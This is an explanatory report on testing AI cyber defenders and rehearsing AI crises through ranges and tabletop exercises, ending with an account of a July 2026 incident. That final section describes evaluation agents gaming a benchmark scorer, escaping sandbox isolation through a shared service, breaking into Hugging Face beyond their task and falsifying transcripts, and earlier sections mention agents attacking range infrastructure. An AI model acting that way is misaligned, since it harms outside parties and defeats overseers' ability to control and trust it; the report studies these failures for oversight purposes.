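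Team J had prepared a script to make its computers harder to attack, but nobody ran it in the first phase because communication broke down. The scoring system counted the attacks made through users in that phase as successful. Testing the script would not have revealed this problem. In team F, some members hesitated to act and passed decisions up to more experienced colleagues, which slowed the team's response. Tammsoo learned of these problems from interviews held about nine months after the exercise, so participants may have forgotten or tidied up some details.

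Locked Shields does not fully test how the parts of an organisation work together. Mäses and colleagues note that it is much easier to write technical, legal and media tasks on a common theme than to make each depend on the others. Connecting them more closely would be realistic but could be unfair, because a team that stopped an attack would have no crisis to explain to the press and so fewer chances to earn points for communication. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) announced a new scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience, so the balance of points may have changed since 2024.

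### AI defenders at Locked Shields

Researchers have been working towards a fully automated blue team since at least 2021. In their design, sensors collect network traffic, logs and requests for help, and AI models interpret them. A separate control program then decides whether to act, for example by restarting a machine or changing a firewall.

That plan predates ChatGPT. Dijk and colleagues' 2025 update proposes using language models first to handle users' requests for help, write reports, correct faulty settings and combine information from different sources. According to Tammsoo, at least one human team had already used AI to answer users' requests in 2024. Dijk and colleagues warn that false statements a model generates can do more harm in a fully automated team because no person would catch them. An attacker might also manipulate the model into issuing harmful commands.

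A joint AI research team from CCDCOE, the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse and the Netherlands Defence Academy has tried out AI in the exercise. Team members took part in the final rehearsal in March 2026, where 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. Pihelgas (2026), a team member, describes the work on the website of the software company Dynatrace. The team has explored using AI agents to sort large numbers of alerts, add background information, pick out the incidents most likely to disrupt services and take over repetitive parts of an investigation.

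In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, and the agents found it separately, at slightly different times. Sharing the first discovery could have protected the other machines sooner. Each agent did its own job, so a test of one agent would not have revealed the delay. Pihelgas does not report scores, so it is unclear how much the agents helped overall. Swiss Cyber Storm's *Automation of Cyber Defense* describes the project's software as early-stage prototypes.

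Researchers have also tested AI on the planning that human leaders do before the exercise. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen gave AI planners the same orders that the 17 blue teams received in 2025. They built five versions of the planner, ran each with three models, and asked three people who had led national teams to rate the plans.

The best plan scored 7 out of 10, and the experts fully approved its choice of what to defend. All the other planners invented some of the things they had to defend or left some out. One version used a separate wargaming tool to improve its plan, but then focused on partly invented technical details and dropped the complete list of what it was defending. The planners also proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. Smaller teams may have some merit, since the best human teams were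 23% smaller than average. Sarjakivi and Moilanen ran each planner three times and analysed only the best response, so a typical plan was probably worse.

### AI defenders against student teams

American student contests offer a more direct comparison between AI and human defenders, because a professional red team attacks all the networks. Anthropic entered its model Claude in a regional qualifier in February 2025, and it came 10th out of 28, though the red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that an animation of fish swimming across the screen defeated Claude in the regional competition. A person could have stopped the animation with one keyboard command.

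A team of up to 32 Claude agents finished seventh out of 11 in the national final in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The other ten teams each had eight students and had won regional contests. AI also helped the red team, although one of the red team's agents installed malicious software on its operator's computer to see what the software did.

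Finishing ahead of four of the country's best student teams is a good result, and newer models may do better. But the contest lasted two days, and people gave little help. A real organisation would want a person who could step in when an agent did something as strange as infecting its own side.

### Attacks with and without a defender

Many tests of AI models' hacking abilities have no active defenders, including the tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the Bank of England discussed in July 2026.

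Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured how much difference an AI defender makes. They have a commercial interest in the answer, since most of them work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or CYBER RANGES, which supplies ranges to governments and armies. One of the two defending models, alias2-mini, was Alias's own, and the company uses the paper to promote AI defence in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*.

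Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. On two of the test networks, it had an hour to capture "flags", planted items that prove it has broken into a machine.

| Defence | Flags captured on a 6-machine network | Flags captured on a 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
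| One agent in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The results were nearly the same whichever model defended. A single agent controlling all 30 machines stopped the attacker completely, for about $2 or less in computing costs.

However, on the larger network the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The researchers counted flags but did not measure whether ordinary users could still work. At Locked Shields, these defenders would have lost many of the points awarded for keeping services running. At the benefits agency, they would have kept the records safe but stopped the payments.

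The researchers also used two larger professional scenarios, one based on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency.

| Scenario | Defender | Machines the attacker took over | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
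| Healthcare and government | None | 16 | About 48 hours over several sessions |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 hours 39 minutes |

The defenders had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrators' passwords. Even so, Claude only slowed the attack on the company. It had changed important passwords but failed to secure the monitoring system that recorded Claude's work. Alias's model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude, but four hours into the exercise it locked itself out of its machine.

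The second scenario makes the defenders look better than they were, because the undefended attack lasted much longer. In the first session of that attack, which took 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker took over only three machines. For Alias's model, the fairer comparison is therefore three machines against none, not 16 against none. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also attribute that result mainly to protections the network already had. They ran each defended version of the professional scenarios only once, so chance may have affected the outcomes.

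The paper's abstract reports that defenders reduced attackers' success to 0–55%, but that range excludes some of the paper's results. When an agent defended only one machine, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, and Alias's model did not reduce the number of machines lost at the company.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain useful tests as AI improves, because attackers and defenders will improve together. That is plausible, but they tested only one attacking model against the defenders, so their results cannot show whether the two sides improve at the same rate.

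AI attackers can also ignore the limits of a test. When defenders blocked them, some attackers turned to the range's infrastructure and the defender's machine, and the researchers had to add explicit limits to the attackers' instructions. In an earlier test without defenders, an attacker looked up published solutions instead of finding its own. The same general problem had much more serious consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

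### Do exercises make defenders better?

In 2022, 93% of Locked Shields participants who answered a survey said they would recommend the exercise to colleagues, though only about 10% of blue team members responded. Their approval does not show that they became better at defending a network.

Mäses and colleagues did not test participants before and after the exercise, because they had limited access to the teams and could not easily repeat such a complicated set of tasks. They also found relatively few studies that objectively linked more interactive training to better performance.

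Tammsoo cites one such study, La Fleur and colleagues' analysis of American student contests in 2020. Teams with more experience or earlier simulation training scored significantly higher on keeping services running, completing assigned tasks and limiting attacks. This is encouraging, but the most capable and enthusiastic students may also be the ones who seek out training. The study also measured success in other contests, not against real attackers.

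The evidence that rehearsals reveal faults in time to fix them is more direct. Team J held a full rehearsal just before the 2024 attacks began, discovered that some of its scripts no longer worked because the exercise network had changed since the previous year, and fixed them. Team P, which had the highest total of the four, had held two large exercises of its own beforehand, though these may not have caused its success.

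Regulators could measure the effect of training more convincingly by giving security staff at some banks time on a range, then comparing how those banks and others handle unannounced attacks several months later. They would need many banks, because the banks' systems and the attacks would also differ.

### From the range to a real network

Locked Shields includes thousands of attacks over two days. Dijk and colleagues note that real attacks are more subtle and use a wider variety of strategies. Real attacks are also rarer, so a detector that performs well in the exercise can perform badly in practice.

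Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of hostile addresses and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In the 2024 rehearsal, with 372 hostile addresses among about 13,000, it would flag about 335 hostile and 126 innocent addresses, so 73% of its warnings would be right. On a real network of the same size with only ten hostile addresses, the same detector would flag nine of those and about 130 innocent ones, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right. An AI defender that automatically blocked every address it flagged would help in the exercise, but on the real network most of the addresses it blocked would belong to innocent users.

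Human defenders can also learn lessons that apply mainly to the exercise. Team F assumed the attackers knew every weakness in its systems, and concluded that fixing 19 out of 20 serious flaws would be no better than fixing none. So it concentrated on isolating its web applications, so that an intruder in one could not reach the rest of the network. Isolation is useful anywhere, but outside the exercise it's also worth fixing the 19 flaws, because many real attackers won't know about the 20th. Members of team P said the exercise's expectations for reports also differed from real practice.

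Tests of automated defence have similar limits. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that published results still depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about what the detectors can observe. Even CybExer, which sells ranges, acknowledges in *Advancing AI-Driven Cyber Defence with armasuisse's Cyber-Defence Campus* that results have to carry over to messier conditions.

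The benefits agency could check this before giving an AI defender control of its network. It could let the defender watch the live network for a month without acting, record every connection the defender would have blocked, and count how many belonged to genuine claimants.

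## Rehearsing decisions in an AI crisis: the RAND and CISA tabletop exercises

A cyber range can show whether defenders can keep a system running, but in a crisis somebody also has to decide when to switch an AI model off, whom to warn and whether to believe the model's developer. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. The exercise doesn't require a working system, so organisers can hold one in an afternoon. RAND, an American research organisation, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, have both used tabletop exercises to rehearse AI emergencies.

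### How organisers build a tabletop exercise

Organisers start with an objective. The benefits agency, for example, might want to find out who can suspend its AI model and how long that would take. The objective determines the roles, which here would include the head of the agency, the caseworkers' manager, a lawyer, a press officer and someone from the company that supplies the model. If possible, people play themselves, because the agency needs to know what those people would do.

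The organisers then write a scenario and divide it into pieces of new information, often called injects, which they release at set times.

| Time | New information | What the players have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A charity reports 40 wrongful refusals, all to people who recently moved house | Is this a fault in the model or an ordinary batch of complaints? |
| 9:40 | The supplier says it has found nothing wrong | Can the agency check for itself? |
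| 10:20 | A newspaper asks whether the model is still in use | Who answers? |
| 11:00 | Managers estimate that suspending the model would delay 3,000 payments | Who has the authority to choose? |

A facilitator presents each piece of the scenario and presses for detail. If the players agree to "suspend the model," the facilitator asks who gives the order, who carries it out and whether the supplier's contract allows it. Notetakers record decisions and hesitations, such as when two people each assume the other will decide. Afterwards the organisers write a review that lists the gaps and, in a well-run exercise, names someone to close each one.

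Unlike a tabletop exercise, a wargame has an opponent who also makes moves. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced an AI model playing Russia in an Arctic conflict. The model had to produce a single Russian decision every turn. In a tabletop exercise, the organisers usually write the later events in advance, so the crisis gets worse whatever the players do. That makes the exercise easy to repeat, but players can't find out whether their plan would have worked or whether an opponent would have found a way around it.

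People often use "war game" and "tabletop exercise" interchangeably. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes one event for members of Congress as both.

### Three European cabinets and a misused model

RAND Europe ran three exercises with senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

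In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed FlowGPT and funded its developer. This gave ministers some influence over the company, but acting against it meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a business the state considered a strategic asset.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computer. Ministers could press FlowGPT's developer to block criminals' accounts, but they had no similar way to stop criminals from using copies of the new model that were already in circulation.

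The players had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A threshold has to be based on something officials can see early. If the benefits agency decided to suspend its model after 100 successful appeals, and appeals took six weeks, the model would keep making the same mistake for at least six weeks. A count of complaints would be quicker, though less accurate.

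The ministers also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was. The government depended on voluntary risk assessments from the developer, which had an obvious interest in the result. The ministers needed a trustworthy evaluation of the model, and they could not make a decision about the wider system because nobody outside the company could test it. The exercise therefore does not support the idea that governments could study only the wider system and do without model tests.

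Other gaps had little to do with the model. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so players could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Players also found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to stay silent or issue a broad public warning.

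### The "Day After AGI" exercises in the United States

RAND's American exercises use the same basic method for more extreme events. Ten to 16 players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security or, in some groups, as themselves. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation, so that RAND can repeat it with many groups. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its website, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which, by one common definition, is AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a person.

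*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then the agents are spreading through computer networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

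In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they would want China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek close cooperation with it at the same time. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

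The American groups worried most about attribution and the European ones about thresholds, but this is probably due more to the scenarios than to differences between the two continents. The American scenario involved 26 deaths, and few people would debate whether that is a crisis. The European players already knew which model the criminals were using, so they had less reason to worry about attribution.

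Both sets of players wanted a way to analyse AI systems quickly without relying entirely on the companies that build them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar problem in six runs of another scenario. China announces no breakthrough, but American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true before they could give the president useful advice.

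This gap is more credible because it appeared in three different crises rather than one. But the three findings are not independent, because RAND wrote all three scenarios and each depended on uncertain facts about AI.

Players in the RAND exercise could also ask for capabilities without paying for them or choosing among them, as a real government would have to. RAND's notetakers recorded the capabilities that players wished they had, including some that the discussion only implied. The Robot Insurgency list runs from backup systems for finance, food and health care to weapons for attacking a rogue AI agent.

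### CISA's exercises and the playbook

CISA's exercises dealt with the narrower problem of what companies and government agencies should tell each other after an attack on an AI system. The first took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

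CISA did not disclose the details of the incident at the time. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, an official said the exercise had helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations. This result is modest but useful, because no test of an AI model would reveal that its developer doesn't know which agency to contact.

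The second exercise, later in 2024, brought in organisations that were adding AI to critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that they and the AI companies tested a draft playbook. CISA published the final version in January 2025. The playbook sets out what information organisations can voluntarily share about an AI security incident and how CISA will handle it.

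There is little public evidence of what has happened to the playbook since. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, borrows the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. This shows that officials still find its wording helpful, but not that anyone has followed the playbook in an emergency or tested the final version.

The same slides show a gap in what the playbook covers. They distinguish attacks on AI systems, as the playbook defines them, from harm caused by people misusing AI or by AI malfunctioning. Criminals using FlowGPT to attack other people's computers would count as misuse. NIST was only beginning to plan its recommendations for responding to such events. A government that followed the playbook could therefore still lack a procedure for the crisis that the European officials rehearsed.

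The contacts that CISA and the companies made in 2024 may also be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump ordered four other parts of the government, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to set up a group for AI developers and essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) reports that public discussions of a new White House task force left CISA out, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. A separate information-sharing centre for the AI industry was still being planned, with no timeline, when a CISA official discussed it with Cybersecurity Dive.

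An AI company that learned in 2024 to call CISA might now have several groups to call. The easiest way to find out which one it should call would be to repeat the exercise with the new groups taking part and a simulated attack that any of them could plausibly be responsible for handling.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against assuming that a duty to report incidents can replace the ability to respond to them. AI companies have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but the distinction is sound, because someone still has to contain an incident after a regulator has been told about it.

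### Millennium Challenge 2002: how organisers can discard a finding

An exercise is only useful if its organisers accept unwelcome results. The best-known case of organisers failing to do so is Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame that the US Joint Forces Command held in July and August that year. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in computer simulations and live manoeuvres. An American blue force faced a red force that played an adversary in the Persian Gulf and was commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general.

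Blue had far better technology and expected to intercept Red's communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle messenger. When Blue's fleet approached, he struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats that overwhelmed the ships' defences. The simulation recorded the loss of 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, the attack could have killed thousands of sailors.

The organisers brought the ships back and continued, and they had a reasonable argument for doing so. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise later stages of the operation, and ending the exercise after a few days would have wasted most of the money. General Peter Pace, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, defended the decision by arguing that a revived blue force could provide many more days of useful experiment.

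The organisers harmed the evidence mainly by restricting what Red could do after the restart. The restart alone would have done little harm, because they could have recorded the first defeat and then looked for further lessons. They ordered Red to turn on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and they forbade it to shoot at some aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Blue won, and Joint Forces Command said the exercise had supported its new ideas about warfare. In its own report, the command later admitted that limits on Red had become so tight that the end of the exercise was scripted.

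Something similar can happen in a tabletop exercise without anyone intending it. Suppose the benefits agency's players spend 20 minutes trying to work out who can suspend the model, and fail. The facilitator, who has two more injects to get through, says, "Let's assume the minister has approved it." Moving on may be the right choice, but the players' failure to answer the question was the most important result of the morning. If the notetaker records only the decisions that followed, the review will give the false impression that the agency suspended its model promptly.

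The danger is greater when the organisation that runs the exercise also owns the plan. Joint Forces Command was testing its own concepts. CISA's collaboration with industry led work on the playbook and also ran the exercises used to develop it. There is no evidence that CISA ignored an awkward result, but an outside notetaker who could publish a separate account would make such a result harder to ignore.

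### Do players behave as they would in office?

The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 player slots in total, and current or former government officials filled 17 of them. Eleven of those officials were in the same group.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
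| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The mix of players affects how much weight the findings deserve. Players said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan how to find and shut down compromised systems. This was fairly good evidence when it came from the fourth group, whose members had worked in the agencies that would write such a plan. The third group consisted mostly of junior analysts, who might not know of an existing plan or have clearance to read it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that an attendee at a different simulation, in April 2025, told the organisers there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and the same caution applies to that remark.

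During a two-hour game, even former cabinet members have no staff sending contradictory advice, no election to lose and no risk of being blamed for deaths. RAND asks for only "light roleplay" and doesn't require players to adopt the views of anyone who has held the post. A player may therefore propose shutting down part of the power grid more readily than a serving cabinet member would.

Some evidence suggests that playing a role helps people anticipate decisions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended. People who read descriptions of the conflicts and gave their judgement were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When groups acted out the parties' roles, their decisions matched the real ones in 64% of cases. Most of the role-players were students, so experience in office was evidently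 not essential.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer easily to an AI crisis. Green's participants chose from a short list of possible outcomes, and the conflicts involved familiar motives such as money and territory. Even under those favourable conditions, more than a third of the role-played outcomes were wrong. Players in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, had to guess the intentions of an AI agent that would not communicate.

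Real events occasionally test an exercise's findings. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services led Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China. The draft report described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and difficulty supplying protective equipment. Both problems appeared within months, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The exercises could not have predicted when a pandemic would come, but they correctly identified weaknesses that the government did not fix in time.

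### How much the results vary between groups

If one group of players notices a problem that another misses, the number of groups affects which problems an exercise reveals. The Robot Insurgency results give a rough idea of how large this effect is.

| Number of runs in which players raised it | Issue |
|---|---|
| Four | Who caused the attack, and how to shut down only the systems most at risk |
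| Two | How the public would react, and what to tell people |
| One | The AI agents might control the communications that any response would need |

The point that only one group raised may be the most serious of the three. Most of the other proposals, including cooperation with China and with private companies, require communications that the agents can't read or block. So the number of groups that mention a problem is a poor measure of its importance.

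Suppose each group independently has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular problem. The chance that at least one of *n* groups will notice it is:

1 − 0.75ⁿ

If each group has a 25% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one group notices it is 58% with three exercises, as in Europe, and 94% with ten. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, held ten exercises with 119 participants on an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident, so they had a good chance of catching problems that most groups would overlook. The calculation assumes that groups think independently, but ten groups of Washington analysts who have read the same reports may all miss the same thing.

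Players' recommendations varied more than the problems they listed. Everyone in the Two Moonshots exercises received the same briefing, but those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an agreement with China. An organiser could probably get either recommendation by inviting mostly one kind of player, which is a good reason to publish the disagreement along with the majority view.

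RAND also changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but it makes it harder to tell whether two groups differed because they had different members or because they had read different versions of the scenario.

### Language models as players

Organisers could run thousands of exercises if language models replaced the human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers are also building applications that use these models to help senior officials plan for scenarios and choose courses of action. For both uses, it matters how the models' decisions differ from people's.

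*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of teams simulated by language models. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices but differed considerably on particular actions. The simulated discussions contained too little real disagreement, and telling the models to play people with extreme attitudes, such as strict pacifists, made little difference to what the teams decided. The lack of disagreement is a serious weakness in a substitute for human players, because much of what RAND learned from its exercises came from disagreements among people who had the same facts.

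Studies conflict on whether models are more aggressive than people. Kenneth Payne's research on language models in simulated nuclear crises produced alarming headlines in 2026. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the research thoughtful but objects to commentators who took it as proof that AI will inevitably make military crises more dangerous. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), which compared a human team with an AI team in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, the people were more aggressive. They repeatedly raised the stakes and showed they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively. The human team's priorities also shifted from immediate provocations to longer-term strategy during the game, while the AI's hardly changed.

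One game with one human team can't establish which side is normally more cautious. The instructions may also matter as much as the model. In the same institute's Arctic game, the designers made the AI playing Russia weigh its aims against the risk of escalation, so any restraint it showed would be partly due to that choice.

Language models may be more useful as opponents than as replacements for officials. An AI adversary that reacts to the players' decisions would turn a tabletop exercise into a simple wargame at little cost. Like the simulated patients and traders, it could help find faults in a plan, but it would not show how likely those faults are.

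### Missing plans and unknown probabilities

Tabletop exercises are best at finding what is missing. If the head of the benefits agency, its lawyer and its supplier are in the same room and cannot say who may suspend the model, then authority is unclear in practice, even if a contract settles the question. One exercise is enough to establish this, and the finding holds even if the scenario is unlikely, because the agency would need to know this for many other faults.

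A successful discussion proves much less because, as in the cyber stress tests, nobody has carried out the plan. For example, the switch that turns off the agency's model may also turn off its payment system. Testing the plan requires something closer to a live exercise, such as Locked Shields, or an unannounced drill.

No number of exercises can show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers choose it. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised the risk of losing control of AI because its possible scale justified the attention. If all four groups then asked for ways to fight a rogue agent, that shows only what people want once they have been told one exists. Similarly, if three of the four groups vote for a response, that doesn't mean a real government would choose it 75% of the time. Girven, writing for RAND's AGI project, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness."

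Exercises can still help compare remedies. For later runs of Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues proposed giving players some of the capabilities earlier groups had asked for, such as rapid attribution of the attack, to see whether these would help. If groups that quickly learn who is responsible still can't agree on what to shut down, slow attribution was not the main obstacle. The comparison would be most convincing if RAND assigned players to the two versions at random and had reviewers judge the resulting plans without knowing which version each group had played.

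## Many AI agents in one environment: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had to imagine AI agents attacking computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. An attack of this kind happened on a much smaller scale in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, AI agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

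Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report and covers events from May onwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concentrates on the week from July 7 to 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

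### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

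About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left their first messages and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity |
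| June 26–27 | Took control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the evaluation but advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and restarted the evaluations |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face login details | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 |
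| July 13–19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | Staff began stopping the evaluations after an alert on July 19 |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, though Modal's own systems were unaffected. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

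Like the players in RAND's simulated attack, OpenAI struggled to work out who was behind the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, and it announced their involvement on July 21.

### Why the agents attacked

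Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because nobody can use the specified flaw to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30–40%. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting the flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked nothing else. But the agents had found the benchmark's published paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running this second check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

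Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

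In their reasoning, many agents had identified the attack as outside their task. One noted this, then concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Isolation, scoring and supervision

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That is sensible if the agents cannot get out, so the safety of the evaluation depended on isolation. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but the shared service connected them.

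A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they really are isolated, one agent gets out on average. If they share what they find, one success is enough for all of them, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

On average, about 630 agents would then have a way out. A test of one agent would give 0.1% in both cases. The calculation assumes that every agent uses a discovery once another has posted it. This is close to what happened in July, when over 90% of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack joined in.

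The scoring failed in a less obvious way. A lenient scorer normally just inflates results, but these agents expected a strict one, many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. This would address the cause more directly than a stricter scorer, because the agents already expected strict scoring and would have had the same reason to cheat.

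Human supervision was the last safeguard. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. Monitoring without intervening would not have spoiled the measurement, because it doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring.

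An alert also has to lead to action. The staff who investigated on June 27 found that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Knight Capital's staff likewise received 97 emails about Power Peg before the market opened. In both cases, nobody with the authority to stop the system understood the warning in time.

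None of the agents alerted a person, although a search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six that considered doing so.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outside researchers tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found gaps.

### What is established and what California alleges

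The dates, the number of agents and the damage are well documented, because OpenAI and the outside investigators both had extensive logs. The agents falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, but every case the investigators found was an obvious test.

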